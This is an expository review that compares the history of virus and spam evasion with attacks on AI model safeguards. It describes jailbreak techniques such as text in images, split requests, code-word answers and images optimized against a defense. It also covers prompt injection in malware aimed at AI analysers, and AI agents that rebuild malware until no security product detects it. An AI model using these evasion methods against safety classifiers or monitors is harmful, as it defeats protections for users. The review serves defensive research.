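Generic decryption relies on the body staying the same, so virus writers began to change the body too. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body in each copy. One copy of the toy virus might contain "FEED THE CAT" and another "GIVE KITTY HER DINNER". Decrypting them no longer helps much, because the scanner has no fixed sentence to search for.

The number of forms a virus can take is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. Ször and Ferrie describe Win32/Ghost, discovered in 2000, which shuffled its ten subroutines into any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Ordinary signatures could still detect it because the subroutines themselves didn't change. Win95/Zperm, from the same year, inserted jumps and do-nothing instructions throughout its code, which left no fixed pattern to search for in the file or in memory.

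Researchers found other patterns they could use for detection. Win95/Puron added filler to its code but always ran the same core instructions in the same order, so a scanner could ignore the filler and check the order. The ACG virus changed its code much more, but when researchers ran it in a simulated computer, it made recognizable requests to the operating system. Even so, most antivirus products missed ACG from time to time. Zmist, one of the most complex viruses of its day, changed the layout of the files it infected in a recognizable way. Legitimate compressed programs can have the same layout, so checking the layout alone would have produced false positives.

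Metamorphic viruses never became common. In *Metamorphic Virus*, Konstantinou (2008) says that no real one had appeared in the wild since Simile in 2002, and attributes their rarity to the difficulty of writing a good mutation engine. Detection doesn't fully explain their rarity, because he also cites research showing that antivirus products still missed some of the best-written ones. Ször and Ferrie say that even ordinary polymorphic viruses took weeks or months to write and often had bugs that kept them from spreading.

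### Whether a model could recognize polymorphic code in general

A signature covers only one virus, while hand-written detectors each cover one engine. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues at Columbia University asked whether a defender could build one model that covers all polymorphic code. They studied shellcode, code that an attacker inserts into a running program through a flaw. Polymorphic shellcode includes a decoder, typically 30 to 50 bytes long, which does the same job as a virus's decryption routine.

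The researchers first generated 10,000 decoders with each of six existing engines. Some engines left the same bytes in every decoder, so a signature could catch everything they produced. But those bytes differed from engine to engine, so a signature for one engine could not detect another's decoders.

A program then searched for new code that could modify itself, as a decoder must. Starting from about 45,000 existing samples, it altered and recombined 10-byte sequences and ran each one to see whether it worked. After several weeks, it had found about two million working sequences and was still finding new ones as fast as ever. Their bytes varied about as much as random ones. The standard deviation at each of the ten positions was between 71 and 86, compared with about 74 for random bytes.

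Song and colleagues concluded that polymorphic code is probably too varied to model with either signatures or statistics. They thought signatures still worked only because defenders had become quick at writing new ones, and that signatures would gradually lose their value. They recommended modeling normal content instead and examining anything unusual more closely. They acknowledged that this approach also has a weakness, because if polymorphic code can look like almost anything, some of it will look normal.

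The two million sequences had to meet a looser standard than real decoders do, so real decoders may have more in common with one another than these sequences did. The study also provides little evidence against running suspicious code to detect malware, since the researchers identified every sequence by running it. Modeling normal content is most practical where that content is predictable, as it may be for a website whose visitors all send similar requests. It is harder for a chatbot, because users ask about almost anything.

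### Packing and sandboxes

Anyone who catches a virus with a built-in mutation engine can study the engine. Attackers can avoid this by putting the malware through a separate program, called a packer, which compresses or encrypts it and adds a routine to unpack it on the victim's computer. They can then make a new version for each victim without releasing the packer. Software companies also pack legitimate programs to make them smaller or harder to copy, so a scanner can't simply block every packed file.

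A sandbox is an isolated computer, often a simulated one, in which defenders run a file and record what it does. Generic decryption looks for the body of a known virus, but a sandbox can also catch malware nobody has seen before if the malware does something suspicious, such as encrypting the user's documents.

Malware can evade a sandbox by behaving harmlessly inside it. Ször and Ferrie point out that a test run on a Sunday would miss a virus that spreads only from Monday to Friday. The Magistr virus infected files only if the computer had an active internet connection. A sandbox can imitate a connection, but malware could test it by looking up an obscure web address, and the sandbox would have to guess the right reply. Ször and Ferrie concluded that some viruses would escape detection in any simulated environment.

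A recent piece of malware used a language model for this check. The program had the model assess whether the computer was safe for it before installing the rest of the malware, according to Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), a summary of research by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Malware that evades a sandbox must eventually run its malicious code on a victim's computer, where a security product can also monitor it.

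### What security products rely on now

Products that protect individual computers now combine several of these methods. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes how these products caught a fake recipe app called Recipe Lister. The app contained a backdoor that would have given the attacker access to the computer. It passed the first check, which examined the file without running it, because it had a certificate identifying its publisher as a real company.

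Two other clues made the app suspicious. The affected organizations had hardly any other software from that publisher, a kind of reputation signal that Google's system for judging downloads also uses. The file's contents also looked almost perfectly random, as packed or encrypted data does. The product sent the file to a sandbox and blocked it after the sandbox identified it as malware. The app reached more than 50 organizations but, according to Unit 42, never ran on a protected computer.

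The app was one of 405 AI-related malware samples that Unit 42 had collected, ranging from programs that query a language model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 of them turned up on customers' computers, and seven of those were versions of the same ransomware. The company's products detected all 12 with the methods they use for other malware. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how attackers write malware but not what the malware does when it runs.

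That conclusion is less reassuring for malware that rewrites itself. Unit 42 identified the samples by their hashes, and a rewritten copy has a new hash, so the search could have missed later versions of the same malware. Malware that nobody had detected couldn't be in the collection. The data from customers' computers also ended in June 2025, more than a year before Unit 42 published its findings.

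Signatures still catch a good deal of malware. Arctic Wolf, another security company, examined malware that attackers had written with AI help and found that 39% of the samples went undetected by every signature-based antivirus product when it collected them, so at least one product detected each of the other 61%. A single product would probably have detected less than 61%, because different products recognize different files. But some of the 39% were probably very new, and antivirus companies may have added signatures for them later.

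### Malware rewritten by language models

Konstantinou thought metamorphic viruses were rare because good mutation engines were hard to write. A language model can rewrite a program on request, which removes much of that difficulty.

The clearest attempt to build this into malware is PROMPTFLUX, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group found in June 2025 and described in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The program prompts Gemini, Google's language model, for new code that antivirus software won't recognize. One version requests a complete rewrite of itself every hour. Google judged the malware experimental. Its author had switched off the function that installs the new code, and the program couldn't yet break into a computer.

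PROMPTFLUX also had a weakness that older mutation engines didn't, because it needed access to someone else's model. Google said it had disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware. An attacker could avoid this by running an open-weight model on the victim's computer, but a capable one is a very large file to hide.

Other attackers use AI to disguise malware before they release it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contain a lot of harmless code, apparently written by a language model to make the harmful part harder to notice. LONGSTREAM has 32 pieces of code that check whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, the model left comments identifying code the program never uses. A disguise this clumsy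 can help defenders recognize the malware, just as some of the tricks in image spam helped them recognize spam.

In the most worrying case, AI agents rewrite the malware instead of the malware rewriting itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to maintain its hacking tools. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If any did, the agents changed and rebuilt it, and they were designed to keep going until no product detected it. The group then used the new version in real attacks. Attackers have long tested malware against antivirus products before releasing it, but here the agents also changed the malware to evade detection.

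In 1997, Nachenberg said that defenders needed only minutes or hours to deal with months of a virus writer's work. Anthropic thinks AI may have reversed this, because attackers can now, at least in theory, change their malware faster than defenders can develop new detections. But the attack group still took signatures seriously, and some of its malware blocked security updates on the victim's computer so that new signatures wouldn't arrive.

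Anthropic's warning is mainly about static detection, which examines a file without running it. However often the agents rewrite a password stealer, it still has to read the victim's saved passwords and send them somewhere, and behavior monitoring can look for that. But if the products the agents tested against also monitored behavior, the agents may have learned to evade that monitoring too. Anthropic doesn't report which kinds of detection the rebuilt malware escaped, or for how long. Its evidence is more recent than Unit 42's and covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

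Security companies now use language models to analyze suspicious files, and some malware authors have begun to target those models. Google's 2025 report describes FRUITSHELL, malware that attackers had already used in real operations and that contains prompts meant to get it past AI-based security systems. By October 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) had applied the term "AI-analysis evasion" to a range of such techniques. This is prompt injection aimed at the defender's model, which may report that the malware is safe if it follows instructions hidden in the file.

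## The case for inspecting content in every modality

Supporters of content inspection see the history of spam and viruses as a series of fixable failures. Image spam and polymorphic viruses got through while filters couldn't read the hidden content, and defenders recovered by building filters that could and keeping them updated. On this view, developers of a multimodal model need a classifier that reads everything the model reads, and they need to keep retraining that classifier.

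### Spam filters that learned

Google's email spam filter is a good example of one that kept up with spammers. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, described the service's defenses in about 2007 and called fighting spam "a success story of real-world machine learning." They gave no error rates, but reported that spam rarely reached the inbox and that users seldom felt the need to check their spam folders for mistakes.

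Engineers chose which features of a message the filter used, and the software learned how much weight to give each one. It had to learn quickly, because a campaign aimed at one bank's customers could change its wording and source every hour. Labels were also scarce. If fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, a filter that treated every unreported message as legitimate would learn to let that spam through.

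Sender reputation also contributed to the system's results, and mail from the worst senders was marked as spam immediately. But a sender's reputation depended partly on how the content filter had classified their earlier mail, so the effects of the two methods are hard to separate.

Spammers kept disguising individual words long after image spam declined. Google (2023) lists invisible characters and homoglyphs, look-alike characters such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Like misspellings, these tricks produce words that aren't in a filter's vocabulary.

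Google's answer was RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which converts words into vectors without a vocabulary. It writes each character's standard code number as 24 binary digits, then feeds up to 16 characters of a word into a small neural network, which produces a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on pairs of versions of the same word, most with typos added, until the two versions had similar vectors. A filter can then treat "V1agra" much like "Viagra" even if it has never seen that misspelling.

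Google says that RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of AI chips by 83%. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that missed spam fell by nearly 18%. If the figures for detected and missed spam come from the same test, the share of spam that the classifier caught rose from about 32% to about 44%. Gmail as a whole catches far more than that, so the test probably used spam that was hard to classify. Still, the classifier reduced both missed spam and false positives, which a developer can't achieve just by making a filter stricter.

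### How developers train and place classifiers

Developers can use one classifier to check the user's prompt before it reaches the model and another to check the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A model with no refusal training then wrote examples of both blocked and allowed requests and answers. Other software translated and reworded the examples and added known jailbreak techniques, and a language model invented new attacks. The researchers trained the classifiers, which are themselves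 language models, on all this material. If a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for user reports.

The input classifier checks the whole prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the model if the estimate gets too high.

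### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. About 183 of them actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. Some participants tried putting text in images, but the best reports relied on rewording the questions to sound innocent or on getting very long answers.

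The prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and tested it on automated attacks about chemical weapons. It cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this version with the low refusal rate.

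Later testing revealed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material and have the model piece it together. They could also have the model answer in code words, which an output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

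The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the old pair, so the researchers looked for a cheap way to decide which exchanges needed a close look. They ended up using a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. On a model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

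Anthropic paid people to attack each design. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
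| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the old pair added about 24%, as in Sharma and colleagues' test. It refuses about one request in 2,000. Most of the people it wrongly refuses are probably scientists and students, since Sharma and colleagues found false positives were more common on chemistry questions.

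The evidence that the newest design is harder to jailbreak is weaker. The 198,000 attempts produced one serious jailbreak. The expected number would be about 1.7 at the previous design's rate and only 3.7 even at the oldest design's rate, so finding one shows little. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

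Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, but only 32% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions and answers in two of the ways attackers had used. Image spammers were similarly limited in how much they could distort their text. But the gap between the two lower scores suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and attackers can look for those.

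### Filters that cover more kinds of harm

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested filters meant for a much wider range of harms. They argue that researchers exaggerate the danger of jailbreaks by attacking models without the filters that real products usually have. They combined ten published text attacks with seven models and six filters. An attack passed only if the filter missed both the prompt and the answer.

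At least one of the six filters tested could detect nearly every attack, but one of them, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request, which makes the result less impressive. Two of the other filters make a better comparison. When GPT-4o was the target, OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, missed at most 4% of any attack, while Llama Guard, a much smaller classifier from Meta, missed between 3% and 48%, depending on the attack.

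The more accurate filter, o3, also flagged more harmless requests (14%, compared with 6% for Llama Guard). These requests were unusually hard to classify because each was on the same topic as a harmful one. For instance, some filters flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed. Each o3 check also took more than 250 times as long as a Llama Guard check and cost about one cent.

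Few of these attacks were designed to get past a filter. When Xin and colleagues changed one attack so that it kept trying until its result also passed OpenAI's moderation filter, its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%. With no filter, the rate was 97.6%. The moderation filter was fairly weak and missed 23% of harmful requests even when they were undisguised. But the result shows that a filter may offer little protection against someone who can test attacks on it freely.

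### Keeping a classifier up to date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak classifier goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 text jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A classifier trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each week the classifier labeled the latest requests itself and trained on those labels, so nobody had to label them by hand. This avoids the shortage of labels that Google had with spam, but it works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the classifier to recognize most of them. If it mistakes a new kind of attack for a harmless request, it will train on the wrong label. The researchers also assumed that attackers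 weren't trying to evade the classifier.

### Classifiers for images, audio and video

A classifier can't inspect an image it never receives. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave three classifiers 100 harmful requests, first as typed text and then as plain text in an image. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the images. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, blocked 99 in each form.

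The two text classifiers blocked neither harmful nor harmless images because the software passed them only the typed part of each message, so their failure to block harmful images isn't evidence of how well they judge content. WildGuard's perfect score on typed requests is also weak evidence that it judges content well, since it blocked about 78% of a set of harmless requests chosen to be difficult.

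The gap matters more when the model behind the classifier rarely refuses on its own. Pixtral-12B, an open-weight model, seldom refused these requests, and without a classifier the image version succeeded 60% of the time. The text classifiers barely changed that rate (59% and 61%), while GuardReasoner-VL cut it to 2%. InternVL3-8B, another open-weight model, refused most of the requests on its own. With a text classifier in front of it, the system refused 91 of the 100 images. All of those refusals came from the model, but a developer who looked only at the total would think the classifier was working.

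Developers can build a classifier for several kinds of input by starting with a model that already accepts them. *OmniGuard* (2025), for example, describes two classifiers made by further training Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model that takes text, images, audio and video. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 systems, including the OmniGuard classifiers and some general-purpose models prompted to judge each input. The table gives miss rates, in percent, averaged across all 15 systems and for the two general-purpose models with the best overall scores.

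| Input | Average | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Image | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Audio | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Text with an image | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Text with a video | 24 | 14 | 21 |
| Video alone | 58 | 69 | 35 |

On these figures, images and audio are no harder to screen than text, which supports the case for content inspection. Video is much harder to screen. The averages are slightly too favorable because one of the 15 systems flagged almost everything, including blank images.

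False positives are a bigger problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues paired harmless pictures with harmless instructions whose wording is common in jailbreaks, such as a request to explain the activity shown. The classifiers flagged 46% of these pairs on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37% and MiMo-V2.5 flagged 25%. The OmniGuard classifiers flagged only 2–3%, but missed more than half of the harmful combinations of text and image. MiMo-V2.5 flagged about 1.5% of ordinary harmless inputs, 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest design refuses. Anthropic's classifiers cover far fewer kinds of harm, which makes a low rate easier to achieve.

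Training a classifier for one job can help. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a small classifier trained to spot unsafe reasoning about images scored 93.1% on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false positives, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5 and 79.6% for Llama Guard 4. But the same researchers built the classifier and the test, and a good score on one test may not carry over to another. For example, OmniGuard's training included harmful videos, yet its two versions missed 69% and 74% of the videos in Wang, Chen and colleagues' test.

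### Converting everything to text

Another approach is to convert every input to text and use a single text classifier. Character recognition can extract the words from a picture, speech recognition can transcribe a recording, and a captioning model can describe everything else. The developer then has only one classifier to retrain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, WildGuard blocked every request when it was given as text and none when it was given as an image, so with accurate transcripts it would have blocked the image requests too.

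Taylor and colleagues listed converting images to text among the useful steps that were expensive for a spam filter. Cost should matter less for a multimodal model, because the developer already pays to run a large network on every image.

The main tricks from image spam have close counterparts in attacks on models:

| Spam trick | Counterpart in attacks on models | Would converting everything to text help? |
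|---|---|---|
| Putting the sales text in an image | Putting a harmful request in an image | Yes, if the converter can read whatever the model can read |
| Cutting a picture into pieces that the mail program reassembles | Splitting a request between an image and text | Only if the classifier reads all the parts together and the text keeps the details that connect them |
| Hiding the advertisement among decoy frames | Hiding harmful frames in a harmless video | Only if the converter covers every frame the model receives |

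Text in an image is harder to extract when an attacker has degraded the image. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) reports that a standard character-recognition program got only about 66% of the words right in degraded images that researchers used to attack models. A classifier working from that text could miss a harmful request if the misread words are the ones that reveal it.

A linear probe might avoid this problem because it works from the model's own activations. If those activations capture the meaning of the words in a picture, the probe might detect it. Cunningham and colleagues' results don't settle whether this works for pictures, but if it does, the defense would not need a converter that reads as well as the model does.

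Most models look at very few frames of a video. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, point out that a model that samples 16 frames from a two-minute video looks at one about every eight seconds, so a four-second clip can fall entirely between two of them. When they inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into ordinary videos, five models failed to mention 91–100% of the clips on average, depending on the type of content.

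These models were describing videos, not screening them for safety. The result is less alarming for jailbreaks than for content moderation, because a request written in a frame the model never sees can't affect it. The danger comes when the classifier and the model sample different frames, so the developer should give both the same ones. Spam filters in 2006 handled split-up images similarly, by assembling them as the recipient's mail program would.

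Sampling more frames won't solve everything, because models can miss harmful content that appears in every frame. Cao and colleagues also laid a transparent but clearly visible harmful clip over every frame, and the models still failed to mention it 82–93% of the time. For one model, they tested the image encoder separately and found that it detected harmful content much better than the full model did. The information had reached the system, but the language model made little use of it. A captioning model with the same weakness would leave the harmful content out of its description of the video.

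### When only the combination is harmful

One objection to converting images to text is that it can lose the connection between a picture and the text sent with it. If a user sends a photo of a neighbor's door key and asks how to copy it, the caption might read "a key on a table" and leave out the tag with the neighbor's name. The caption and the transcript of the question are both accurate, but the classifier no longer has the detail that made the request suspicious.

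Classifiers that process the picture directly also miss many of these requests. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' test, the 15 systems missed an average of 61% of the cases where the text and image were each safe but harmful together. The systems received both parts together, so conversion didn't cause the misses. The best of them, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, missed 27%, but it also flagged 74% of the harmless pictures with suspicious wording.

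A developer could have another model rewrite the picture and text as one sentence before inspection. This often made models safer in Liu and colleagues' test, but the rewriting model would still have to detect the connection between the picture and text that the classifier might miss.

Supporters of content inspection have a stronger reply, which is that defenders can inspect the model's answer too. However the user splits a request, the model has to put the parts together before it can help, and its answer is usually text. Generic decryption relied on much the same fact. The scanner let a virus decrypt itself and then searched the result. Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered requests often became detectable once the model started to answer, because it began by reassembling the pieces.

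Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard blocked only 28–30 of 100 disguised text requests as the attacker would have sent them, but 98 when it was given the original requests. A real defender doesn't have the originals, but the model's answers may reveal much of their content, so checking answers could help substantially. Checking answers is both content inspection and a form of behavior monitoring.

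### When harmful requests look legitimate

A classifier can process all of the content correctly and still fail to detect the user's intent. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as filters against several kinds of text jailbreak. The filters let through about 2% of the attacks that hid a request in odd-looking computer code, but about 75% of those that presented it as an ordinary question about the past. Filtering cut the success rate from 61% to less than 2% for the code attacks, but only from 57% to 43% for the historical questions.

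The success rates may overstate the harm. The judge, GPT-4, counted an answer as unsafe if someone could plausibly misuse it, so a general account of how a past crime worked might qualify. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with their prototype. They thought many of the answers people got by rewording harmful questions to sound innocent were less useful than the scores suggested. When an attacker removes every sign of harm from a question, the model may answer the harmless version instead of the harmful one.

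Some answers, however, can serve both good and bad purposes, and people disagree about how a model should handle requests for them. When Xu and colleagues surveyed users about everyday examples, many wanted the model to answer some of them despite the risk of misuse. Classifiers also struggle when boundaries are unclear. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' test, four of the best systems were right about 90% of the time on obvious categories such as fraud, but only 55% of the time on sensitive topics such as politics and ethics.

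Developers can avoid part of this problem by judging how dangerous the answer would be instead of what the user intends. Anthropic's rules for chemical weapons work this way. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with purifying a restricted chemical, so refusing everyone does relatively little harm. Refusing everyone who asks how to open a lock without a key would do much more harm. A locksmith and a burglar could send the same photo and the same words, and a classifier given only the request would have to allow both or block both.

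## The case for watching what the model does

A classifier that checks requests has to handle every disguise a user can invent. Supporters of behavior monitoring would rather check later, once the disguise is gone. They draw on generic decryption, an antivirus technique that worked because a polymorphic virus had to decrypt itself before it could do anything else. A jailbreaker faces a similar constraint. Whether a request arrives as noisy text in a picture, as speech or in several pieces, the model has to decode its meaning before it can give useful help. The developer can therefore inspect the model's answer, internal activations or actions, whatever form the request took.

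### How far the comparison with viruses holds

In some ways, an AI developer has an easier job than an antivirus company did. The antivirus company had to guess how long its scanner should run each suspicious program, whereas the developer runs the model on every request anyway, and every answer ends. Some viruses also avoided detection by behaving harmlessly in the scanner's simulated computer. That trick doesn't help a jailbreaker, because the developer monitors the same run that produces the answer. The developer loses these advantages with an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it on their own computer can remove the monitoring.

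The comparison fits what the inspector finds less well. Every copy of a polymorphic virus decrypted to the same body, so a signature could identify it. A model's answers to the same question vary in wording, and its activations vary with the prompt's phrasing and image. A harmful answer is more like a metamorphic virus, which had no fixed body to search for. The inspector has to judge meaning, so it will miss some attacks and flag some harmless requests.

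A virus also had to turn into instructions that the victim's processor could run, whereas a model's answer only has to be useful to the person who asked for it. That person can decode the answer later, away from the developer's systems, so the developer may only ever see the encoded text.

### Checking the answer

If a model answers in text, an output classifier only has to read text, whether the request was typed or photographed, and the answer will be much the same either way. Output inspection should also help against optimized images. These may contain no words for an input filter to extract, but the harmful answer still appears in writing. A model that answers with pictures or speech needs a classifier that can process those too.

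The developer has to decide when to check the model's output. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that if a classifier checks only the finished answer, users may already have read something harmful. Holding back the whole answer until it is checked avoids this but makes everyone wait. The output classifier described in *HaloGuard 2.0* instead checks the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

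Checking an unfinished answer introduces two new kinds of error. The classifier may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or it may stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the important part. An explanation of how a lock works, for example, could lead to advice on buying a better lock or on opening a neighbor's.

A weak classifier is still weak when it checks a model's output. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's moderation classifier checked both the requests to a Llama model and its answers. One automated text attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the classifier caused many more refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Anthropic's much narrower classifiers have done better.

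A jailbreaker can also ask for a disguised answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had the model refer to sensitive chemicals as food flavorings, or answer in riddles. A classifier can recognize some disguises, such as standard computer encodings, from the answer alone. Private code words are harder to recognize this way, which is one reason Anthropic adopted its exchange classifier, which reads the question as well as the answer.

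That solution weakens the original argument for checking outputs. If part of the question is in a picture, a classifier that needs the question must also read the picture, so the attacker's image matters again. A text-only classifier may miss the connection between the code words and their meaning.

### Reading the model's activations

Even if the answer is in code, the model has to work out the real question to produce it. Its activations may therefore reveal a harmful request that the text conceals.

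To train a detector, developers run the model on conversations labeled harmful or harmless and record the activations at each token. They then adjust the weights of a linear probe until its scores match the labels. Each label covers a whole conversation, but many harmful answers begin with harmless sentences. A probe that learned to flag those sentences would also stop innocent answers that begin the same way.

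Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. First, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger it. Second, they gave each position in the conversation a different weight in training:

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at position t, the sum covers every position in the conversation, and τ is a constant set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful conversation, the probe can score the harmless opening low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation carries a large penalty.

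The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get information about CBRN weapons. With the probe set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than either alone. Because the attacks were recordings, nobody was adjusting them to evade the probe.

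Other researchers have built detectors of this kind for images. *SALLIE* (2026) describes one that trains on text and images together and decides before the model writes anything. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares several detectors on three models and five types of attack. Detectors that used the model's internal activations generally did better on average than those that didn't, but they didn't always do better on their worst attack. A detector with a good average can still handle one type of attack badly.

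### What an image changes inside the model

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why adding an image can help a harmful request succeed even when the request stays in plain text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open-weight model, even a blank picture raised the success rate by 28 percentage points. Newer models seem less sensitive to this, since plain noise made almost no difference in Wang and colleagues' test.

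Wei and colleagues argue that a jailbroken model still recognizes the harm in a request but fails to refuse. Earlier researchers had suggested that the image prevents this recognition. Wei's team compared the activations for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered, and found three distinct clusters. If they are right, a successful jailbreak still leaves evidence of the harmful request inside the model, which this kind of monitoring needs.

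The clusters alone are modest evidence, because the harmless requests came from a different dataset and their topics or style may explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues also report safety warnings in many of the harmful answers, but they counted phrases such as "it is important to note", which chatbots use in all sorts of answers.

Their experiments on changing the activations are more convincing. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and the researchers computed a "jailbreak direction" for each one. They took the average activations for 50 successful jailbreaks, subtracted the average for 50 refused requests, and scaled the result to a length of 1. To check a new request, they run the model with and without the image, and calculate how far the image has moved the activations in that direction:

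s = (h − h₀) · d

Here h is the list of activations with the image, h₀ is the list without it, and d is the jailbreak direction. If s is more than 20% of the total distance the activations moved, the defense subtracts s × d from h and lets the model continue.

Suppose there were only two activations, with values (1, 1) without the image and (4, 5) with it. Suppose also that the jailbreak direction were (1, 0). The image moves the activations by (3, 4), a distance of 5, and s is 3. Since 3 is 60% of 5, the defense subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (1, 5). The rest of the image's effect remains, so the model can still use the picture.

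Wei and colleagues tested the defense on six open-weight models. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, without and with the defense. The first test paired a typed harmful request with a related picture. In the second, which they report for three models, the text was harmless and only the picture conveyed the harm.

| Model | Typed request, no defense | Typed request, defended | Harm only in picture, no defense | Harm only in picture, defended |
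|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 12.4 | 67.0 | 35.3 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 | 2.1 | 66.8 | 9.2 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 | 6.1 | 67.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 | 0.9 | – | – |

The defense made a large difference on the older models. Qwen3-VL-8B already refused nearly all of these requests, so it had little room to improve. The weakest result was for LLaVA-1.5-7B when only the picture conveyed the harm, where more than a third of attacks still succeeded. That weakness matters because cross-modal attacks often work that way, though the other two models did well on the same test.

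Moving LLaVA's activations by the same amount in a random direction left the success rate almost unchanged, at 84.2%, so the jailbreak direction specifically affects whether the model refuses. It also carried over between sets of attacks, as directions computed from two other datasets gave success rates within 1.7 points of the original. The jailbreak direction is the closest thing here to a virus signature, though it applies to only one model and matches attacks only approximately.

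An attacker who knows the direction could try to make an image that avoids it. Wei and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with full access to both the model and the defense. An image optimized without regard to the defense succeeded on 79% of 100 requests when the defense was off and 12% when it was on. The best of three images optimized to evade the defense succeeded on 14%. That is encouraging, but Wei and colleagues were testing their own defense, and they tried only one attack method on one old model.

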